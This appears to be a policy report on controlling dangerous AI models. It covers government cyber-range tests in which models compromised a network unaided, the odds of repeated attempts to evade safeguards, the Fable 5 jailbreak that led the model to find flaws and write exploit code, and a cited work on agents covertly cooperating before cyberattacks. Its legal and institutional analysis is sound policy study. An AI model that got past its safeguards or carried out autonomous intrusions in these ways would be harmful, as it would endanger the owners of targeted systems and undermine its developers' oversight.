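On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and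 $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic security controls, but no security team watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords or other credentials.
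- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The missing security team and the setup error seriously limit what the test shows. In effect, the models began with a foothold inside the network and nobody tried to remove them, so the test doesn't show that they could break into a guarded company from outside and stay there. Because the safeguards were missing, the test is a good guide to what a thief could do with the stolen weights, or what anyone could do with an equally capable open-weight model, though a poor one to what the public can do with OpenAI's service. An agency concerned with proliferation should therefore want tests run without safeguards.

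The researchers tested the model alone, so the result doesn't measure uplift. But a model that can complete an attack from a single high-level goal would greatly help someone with no hacking skill.

A model also beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so the test can no longer show which of two strong models is better. Tests graded by difficulty stay useful for longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top grade, "Elite".

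How well safeguards work depends heavily on how many times an attacker can try. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to evade its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why developers also watch for accounts that keep trying.

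### Why some tests stay secret, and what that costs

Testers have good reasons to withhold details. Publishing an attack plan or a working method of getting round safeguards helps attackers. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the test questions. Tests for biological weapons can reveal what intelligence services know about foreign programmes. GAO therefore removed its prompts from the public report and did not say which chatbot produced each result.

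The drawback is that outsiders can't check the findings or act on all of them. For example, a school choosing a chatbot can't use a finding about an unnamed "Platform C". The White House has gone further and kept its whole framework for evaluating frontier models unpublished, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Developers and the public therefore have to trust its decisions without seeing the criteria. The dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic took two models offline, shows how quickly that trust can be lost. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow way of evading its safeguards.

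An agency could keep its test questions secret and still publish the number of runs, the conditions, the pass mark and the error rates. It could also publish a hash of the test file before testing begins, so that reviewers with security clearance could later confirm that nobody had changed the questions to suit the result.

### Tracing who made or used a model

Investigators can often identify the model that someone altered by comparing its weights with those of the harmful version. This leads them to the original developer, who has usually done nothing wrong. To find the person who altered the model, they need the hosting site's upload records, and a careful criminal will have used a false name.

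Users of closed models are easier to trace because the developer has their requests, payment details and internet addresses, and can link accounts that behave alike. Anthropic labels such a cluster a "Generative Threat Group" so that it can follow the group without knowing anyone's name, though police still need a name to make an arrest.

Microsoft's lawsuit shows how the records can help identify people. In February 2025 the company publicly named four alleged developers of the resale scheme, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. After a court let Microsoft seize the group's website, members began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Microsoft would have had no stolen keys to trace, and investigators would have depended on informants, payments and seized computers.

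### Hersman's fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to combine information from AI developers and intelligence services. Developers see suspicious requests but seldom know who is behind them, and intelligence services that know about dangerous groups can't see those groups' conversations with a chatbot. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction.

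The centre would share classified warnings with developers, receive their reports of suspicious behaviour, assess threats and run classified tests of frontier models. It would begin with biology, where Hersman thinks government and industry lack the channels they have for cyberattacks. Few company employees could get clearance, so the centre would issue "tear-line" versions of its warnings, which leave out the most sensitive parts.

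Companies have legal reasons not to share what they find. A developer that discovers its model can help with a weapon may break export controls by passing on the technical details, and competitors that share information with each other may face antitrust claims. Hersman wants legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and a rule against using the data they share to punish them. Under this proposal, companies would hand over high-risk prompts, outputs and patterns of behaviour, but no identifiable user logs, and the centre would stay separate from law enforcement.

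These limits make the proposal more acceptable, but without identifiers the centre can't tell when requests to different companies come from the same person. A man might ask one chatbot how to grow a microbe and another how to spread it, and each company would see only one odd request. As a partial remedy, companies could use a shared secret key to turn email addresses and payment details into codes. The centre could then see that two codes match without seeing a name, and a court could decide whether to unmask the account. This would miss anyone who used different details for each service. Even so, the centre would be a clear improvement on telephone calls between people who happen to know each other, and Congress could create it without first creating a regulator.

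### How a first attack might happen

Detection also depends on where analysts expect to look. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, starts from the premise that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has already succeeded and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, also works on safeguards for open-weight models.

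The approach is useful for detection because each kind of mistake leaves evidence in a different place. A developer's mistake might show up in its safety tests or logs, a distributor's in the history of an upload, and a government's in a warning that never reached the right office. For each prediction, an agency could ask who would notice the first sign and whom they would tell. The weakness is that a prediction about a first event can be tested only once, after the damage has happened.

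Specialists disagree about how dramatic that event would be. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from West Point's counterterrorism centre, argues that many feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects a cumulative effect, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. But chatbots are cheap and easy to use too. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Antonia Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer study, reports that the Nigerian group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations. An agency that watched only for engineered viruses would probably miss the more common danger, an ordinary attack that AI has made somewhat more effective. A piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argued that AI laboratories should take conventional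 attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

### The objection to scanning

Civil libertarians object most strongly to scanning people. The base-rate problem is far worse for users than for files. If 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack, the screen in the earlier example would raise 95 true alarms and 999,999 false ones. The people wrongly flagged would include novelists, nurses and frightened teenagers, and some of them would stop asking questions they had every right to ask.

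A scanner built for one purpose can also be used for others. In 2021 Apple planned to check photographs on customers' own phones against a list of known child abuse images. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that a government could make such a system search for anything else by changing the list, without the phone's owner knowing. Apple dropped the plan the next year. A government could likewise expand a secret list of dangerous AI requests to cover protest tactics as well as nerve agents.

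Supporters reply that the monitoring already happens. OpenAI rates accounts for risk, gives those it considers higher-risk a stricter version of the model and watches high-risk users more closely. A company may also have information that the police need. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account for content about violence. It considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. The following February the account's holder carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a lower threshold would also have sent the police the names of many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

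Another reply is that a major attack would bring much harsher measures. The article in Breaking Defense lists mandatory data collection and surveillance among the likely results. That is plausible, given how governments reacted to the attacks of September 2001, but the same argument could justify almost any power less harsh than those expected after an attack.

The objection is much weaker for published models. Their makers have offered the files to everyone, so testing them invades nobody's privacy, and a false alarm does little harm if a person reviews it and the uploader can appeal. American law on child abuse images offers a useful limit for private conversations. Online companies must report such images when they find them, but the law doesn't require them to search. If it did, a court might treat the search as the government's own, which normally requires a warrant, and exclude evidence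 found without one. An agency could follow the same division by requiring developers to report any credible plan for mass harm they find, while the government would need a warrant to read a particular person's conversations.

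## Legal powers to stop a model from spreading

An agency that has tested a model and found it dangerous still needs legal authority to act. A government could give it four powers: criminal prohibition, licensing before release, emergency suspension, and seizure or disruption of a criminal service. Each suits a different class of AI. In June 2026 the United States used a law written for other purposes to stop two models, and the episode shows most of what a better law would need.

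### Four powers and the AI they suit

Criminal prohibition punishes people for making, supplying or sometimes possessing a forbidden thing. It suits purpose-built harmful AI and converted models but not dual-use ones, whose developers have usually done nothing wrong.

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until the agency approves it. This suits the most capable dual-use models, because they come from a few companies that have too much to lose by ignoring the law. It would not work for the many small models on hosting sites, because their makers would submit more applications than any agency could read.

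Emergency suspension stops a service that is already running, so it suits closed models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. For an open-weight model, such an order would stop only the developer's own service.

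Seizure and disruption are used against people who won't obey an order. A court lets the police, or a company that the offenders have harmed, take over the website addresses and servers that a criminal service uses. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten people it could not yet name, over the resale of stolen access to its AI service. It made the suit public the following month. The judge granted a temporary order before the defendants knew of the case, and Microsoft used it to take over a website at the centre of the scheme. In February 2025, the company named four alleged developers and said that it had identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, and was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors.

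A civil suit can't send anyone to prison, however, and one of the four named developers was in Iran, which does not extradite people to the United States.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States briefly had something close to a licence for models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. A company needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for recipients based in the United States and certain allied countries.

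Weights that anyone could download were exempt. American export rules generally do not cover published information, and Commerce officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. They also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model instead. Each exemption makes sense, but together they meant that a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in India and none to publish them for the whole world.

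Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. When Commerce officials wanted to stop a model a year later, the control list had no entry for weights, so they had to find another legal basis.

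### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company, quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the government had helped to test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

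The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report within days of the model's release.

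At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no facts to show why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

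Many of the people who lost access were defenders. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had to stop evaluating the models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Ordinary businesses could be using Fable 5 without knowing it, because a sales or coding tool might pass requests to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every such connection and work out which foreign staff could reach the models through it.

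Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

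#### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned reluctantly to export controls when the company refused. Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

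In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It says the flaws were minor and already known. Over the next two weeks, the company tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

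Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but other people can run most of the models it named, so a false claim would be easy to expose. If the results are right, any ability the order blocked was available elsewhere. The officials' first reaction may still have been reasonable. On 12 June they had a credible report of a working bypass in a model that was three days old, and they could not know whether a variation on it would unlock something much worse. A pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend, but the order is harder to defend because it had no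 end date and gave no facts to support the risk it named. It also covered Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak bypassed safeguards that Mythos 5 mostly lacked by design.

#### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without a public draft or comment period. Officials had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, though Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. Several law firms and reporters called Lutnick's letter the first use of export controls on access to a particular AI model.

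Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

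Neither the regulation nor the Act fit the order well. The regulation is about particular countries, but the order applied equally to customers in Ottawa and Beijing. The Act requires agencies to consult each other and give public notice before officials identify a technology as one to control. In Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip it.

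The order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. The rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawful permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, it needs whatever licence it would need to send the code to Canada. Rozenshtein points out that a control on Anthropic's weights could have kept some of its own researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

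#### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The deemed-export rule applies only when technology is released. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this probably isn't a release, because the Bureau wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not enough. The Bureau's older advice on cloud computing also treated software as outside export law when people use it over the internet without receiving its code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

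Commerce officials could answer that asking a model enough questions amounts to a transfer, because a rival can train an imitation on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard essay replies with the older example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes, with a lot of work, turn it back into something like its source code. By analogy, the possibility of laborious copying should not turn every answer into an export.

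Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some hacking tools. An answer containing working attack code might therefore be controlled technology. But this would justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers, not for a whole service that also drafts letters and corrects spreadsheets. Officials defending a complete ban on that basis would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

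Under the law as it stood in June, the critics have the stronger case about hosted access. But a developer that emails its weights to a foreign company has plainly transferred something, and a court would find it much easier to call that an export.

#### The lawsuit

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its complaint argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

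Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and settled its dispute by negotiation. The company promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In return, Lutnick withdrew the controls but kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, objects that the letter of 30 June contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Although the firm is not neutral, it describes the terms fairly.

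The order did show that emergency suspension works on a closed model. A single letter ended access to two frontier models worldwide in one evening. No nuclear inspector could have eliminated a stock of uranium that way.

### The bills of late 2026

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. By the end of the month, officials had taken one company's models off the market. OpenAI, at the government's request, was releasing a new model first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. American developers already faced something like a licensing system, but no statute set out how it worked.

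Members of Congress have been trying to write such a law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks in September between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and senators from both parties. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state laws on AI. Opponents blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September.

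Three bills on frontier models stood out by early December. Hashim and colleagues compare them.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What allows the government to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary finds a release unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet government safety standards |
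| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Nothing further; a developer cannot release an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | The government judges the model dangerous, without binding federal safety standards |

Private verifiers could work for ordinary safety audits, but they are a poor choice for testing a model's weapons risks. The best of those tests draw on secret intelligence, which the government would have to share with each verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan for approval before release, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government testers could therefore be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. Supporters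 of private verifiers reply that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. One of them, quoted in Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, wants a competitive market of verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results.

The three bills also differ in who bears the burden of slow testing. Under MONITOR, the developer has to wait if the testers fall behind. If the government must instead make a finding before it can block a model, the model stays on sale while testing continues. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that approval before release works only as well as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

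A more immediate weakness of SAFE is that most of its measures would begin only 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Open-weight models trail the closed leaders by about four months on average. At that rate, anyone could download the equal of a leading closed model released on the day the bill became law about four months later, more than a year before the government had to test newer models. Until that testing began, emergency orders would be the main protection, so their terms deserve at least as much care as the rest of the bill.

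None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Trahan's first version of FRONTIER, introduced in July, had a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Obernolte is not formally a co-sponsor of the revised version, so SAFE is the only one of the three with support from both parties. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one.

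### What a fair power to stop a model needs

Most complaints about the June order were about how officials used their power. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". American courts already have a procedure for urgent orders of this kind, and Microsoft used it against the resellers. To get a temporary restraining order without telling the other side, an applicant must swear to specific facts that show immediate and irreparable harm, and explain why it should not have to give notice. The order lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. The people it binds can give two days' notice and ask the judge to end it. Lutnick shut off a lawful product without meeting any of the conditions that Microsoft had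 to meet to take over a criminal website.

A statute on harmful AI should first require the agency to show, with a test that others can repeat, that a model gives serious help with a harm named in the law, and more help than people can already get elsewhere. After the June dispute, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they require, and how easily other people could find them. If Anthropic's retests are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The House members raised the same issue in their letter when they asked whether the department had judged all models by one standard.

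If the agency judges a model by comparing it with others, each of five companies selling equally dangerous models can cite the other four in its defence. The agency should therefore be able to act against all five at once. But if people have already downloaded an equally dangerous open-weight model, suspending the closed ones protects nobody, and the agency would do better to warn defenders.

Some drafters prefer a numerical threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the company's proposal would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. A number would give officials and judges a definite standard to argue over, but this threshold is high. An attack that closed one city's hospitals for a week might not reach it.

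The developer also needs written notice of the facts that worry the government. Anthropic had to infer from conversations what its model had done wrong. Where evidence is secret, officials can show it to a judge and to company staff with security clearance. In an emergency, the notice might come an hour before the order, but it should still state what the company would have to do to get the order lifted.

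An agency should start with the mildest remedy that removes the danger. It could order a developer to fix a fault by a deadline, switch off one function, limit the model to verified users or, if none of that is enough, suspend it. In June the remedies came in nearly the reverse order, with the shutdown first, then access for approved organisations, and finally the filter that resolved the dispute. An order to build that filter within two weeks, with the hacking functions off in the meantime, would have left hundreds of millions of people with a working product. It would also have spared the company from sorting its customers by nationality, which has little to do with whether they are dangerous.

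An appeal has to be fast, because the model will be out of date by the time an ordinary lawsuit reaches judgment. It also should not depend on the developer's willingness to bring one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already in court with the Pentagon over another matter, so it had good reasons to settle quietly. The statute could send every suspension to a judge automatically and give customers such as Legion a right to be heard.

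Finally, the order should expire. Under the 14-day limit, the June controls would have lapsed on 26 June unless officials had persuaded a judge to extend them. Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for approved organisations that same day, so the limit would not have sped up his decision much, but it would have required him to produce his evidence.

Judges already review secret wiretap applications about subjects they have never studied, so they could review a suspension too. Officials may object that judges know little about hacking and that a hearing could expose secrets, and both are real difficulties. The suspension would take effect before the hearing, so waiting for the judge's decision would not make the public less safe.

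### An open-weight release

These rules work only if the agency can still stop a model after finding a danger. If a developer publishes a model's weights on Monday and testers confirm on Thursday that the model gives serious help with making a pathogen, every remedy on the list would come too late, because nobody can recall the copies.

The agency therefore has to decide before the developer publishes the weights. With a closed model, it makes sense to let the developer release it while the agency keeps the power to suspend it. With an open-weight model near the frontier, the agency should have a fixed period to test the weights before release. The June executive order contemplated up to 30 days of government access before the release of a frontier model, and a similar period would be enough here. The developer could publish unless the agency objected in time. An objection would have to meet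 the same standard of evidence before a judge, and the agency's hold would expire unless the judge renewed it.

The agency could reasonably ask for a short first hold on weaker evidence than it would need for a suspension, because a mistaken one-month hold sets researchers and businesses back a month, but nobody can undo a mistaken release. But a hold that officials can renew indefinitely amounts to a ban, and American courts are suspicious of any system that makes people ask permission before they publish. Each renewal should therefore require stronger evidence than the last, or a plan for how defenders will use the extra time.

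MONITOR and SAFE would give the government a chance to stop a model before its release, because MONITOR requires approval first and SAFE requires tests before deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act would not, because a switch works only on machines that the developer controls. The export law that Lutnick relied on does the least, because it generally does not cover weights that a developer has published, although it allowed him to stop a filtered service that revealed no weights.

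### A maker who ignores the law

If a large company defied an order, the agency could seek fines and prosecutions. It could also order cloud companies and chip owners to cut the company off, and the company would soon lose the data centres that a frontier model needs. Most developers with customers and investors would comply before the agency took these steps.

A criminal seller won't apply for a licence, and written notice would only give him time to move his files. A fair procedure therefore has to let a judge grant a secret first order for the reasons the applicant gives. The evidence, the short time limit and a hearing afterwards protect everyone else. The order can work even if the seller ignores it, because it also binds the registrar that controls his web address, the company that rents him a server and the firm that handles his payments, and these businesses will usually obey it.

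Taking over shared infrastructure can also hurt bystanders. In 2014 a court let Microsoft take over 23 web domains belonging to No-IP, a small American company whose services criminals were using to control infected computers. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its systems could not handle the traffic, and by No-IP's account millions of legitimate users lost their connections. Microsoft returned the domains within days. An agency that wants to seize shared servers should have to show the judge beforehand how it will keep lawful customers online, and should pay for the damage if it fails to do so.

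Seizing a service does not destroy the model behind it. If the seller ran a converted open-weight model, he can load another copy on another server under another name, and the agency has to begin again. He still loses customers and reputation each time, and criminals who have paid for a service that vanished may hesitate to pay again. The police can end the cycle only by arresting him. If he lives in a country that won't cooperate, an American court can at most keep removing the parts of his business that pass through countries that do.

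## Where the agency should sit and how far it can reach

An agency needs model testers to hold back a dangerous release, and lawyers, police and help from other governments to shut down a criminal seller. A government could put this work in a new independent agency, its trade ministry, or its intelligence or nuclear security services. It could also leave existing bodies in charge and create a centre to coordinate them. The United States already has partial versions of every design except the independent agency.

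### Four designs

| | Independent agency | Office in a trade ministry | Intelligence or nuclear security unit | Coordinating centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Whatever its statute grants | Export controls; anything more needs a new law | Few over companies at home | None of its own |
| Expertise | Has to hire it | Trade, chips and some model testing | Attackers and weapons | Borrows it from members |
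| Secrecy | Needs cleared staff and secure premises | Limited, but workable | Strong, so outsiders can check little | Depends on its least careful member |
| Speed | Slow to create | Can act within hours | Quick to test, slow to share results | Quick to pass on warnings, slow when members disagree |
| Who might capture it | The few companies it licenses | Exporters, or the minister | Services that want the tools for themselves | Whoever chairs it |

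An independent agency in the United States is usually a commission whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms, so a new president inherits most of them. Congress could give a new one exactly the powers the job requires, but creating it would take time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though it started with staff and rules from older agencies. A year is a long delay because open-weight models now take about four months to catch up with closed ones.

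A trade ministry can start sooner. The US Commerce Department licenses chip exports and houses CAISI, so the officials who can stop a sale and the people who can test a model both work for the Commerce Secretary. In June 2026 the secretary took two models off the market in one evening. But much of the department's work is helping American companies sell abroad, and House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia influenced the department's Megaspeed investigation.

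The intelligence and nuclear services know the most about attackers and weapons. They may be the only place where the work on nuclear weapons can be done, because American law keeps much of bomb design secret and only cleared staff can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has already helped Anthropic develop a filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

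These services are less suited to work on hacking, because they use hacking tools themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it. Someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. The next month the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. A service that exploits such flaws may prefer to keep a model that finds them for its own use. Britain has reduced this conflict of interest by giving the defenders at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, a separate public identity as the National Cyber Security Centre.

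The usual American example of a coordinating body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies. They have 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide. On that schedule, a model could be 105 days old before a decision was made. Hersman's fusion centre would be faster, but only because it would share warnings and leave the decisions to others.

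### What became of three American proposals

In October 2022 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which has teams working on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it handles. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, won the $250,000 contract. It delivered a 247-page report in February 2024, after speaking to more than 200 officials, experts and company employees.

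TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes Gladstone's plan for a new federal agency that would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had needed. Developers would need permission to train or deploy models above a lower threshold. Gladstone also wanted the authorities to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations.

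The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about the report or say whether the bureau had added AI to its list. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ceiling without an outside shock. So far, Congress has created neither the ceiling nor the agency. One of the plan's three authors left to found a political fundraising group that aimed to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none by then.

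A fixed ceiling on computing power would have become less effective over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a model that required GPT-4's computing power in early 2024 would require about 6% of it today. Gladstone anticipated this and suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it conceded that this might not be feasible. American courts would probably not allow it, given how they treated the licensing of encryption code.

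ControlAI wrote its plan while CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the institute leaves the Commerce Department and becomes a regulator under a panel of commissioners. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, with the two parties roughly balanced. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for it, and an expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Companies would need three kinds of licence:

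- a training licence for any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train;
- a compute licence for any cloud company or data centre that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, with a duty to track its hardware and identify its customers; and
- an application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, who would have to declare its purpose.

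The compute threshold is low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it at their rated speed, while the export rule of November 2026 treats about 760 as significant. A data centre at the threshold would take more than three years to complete a training run large enough to require a licence. The compute licence would therefore cover many universities that could not practically train such a model, but the customer checks would make it harder for criminals to rent chips for a converted model.

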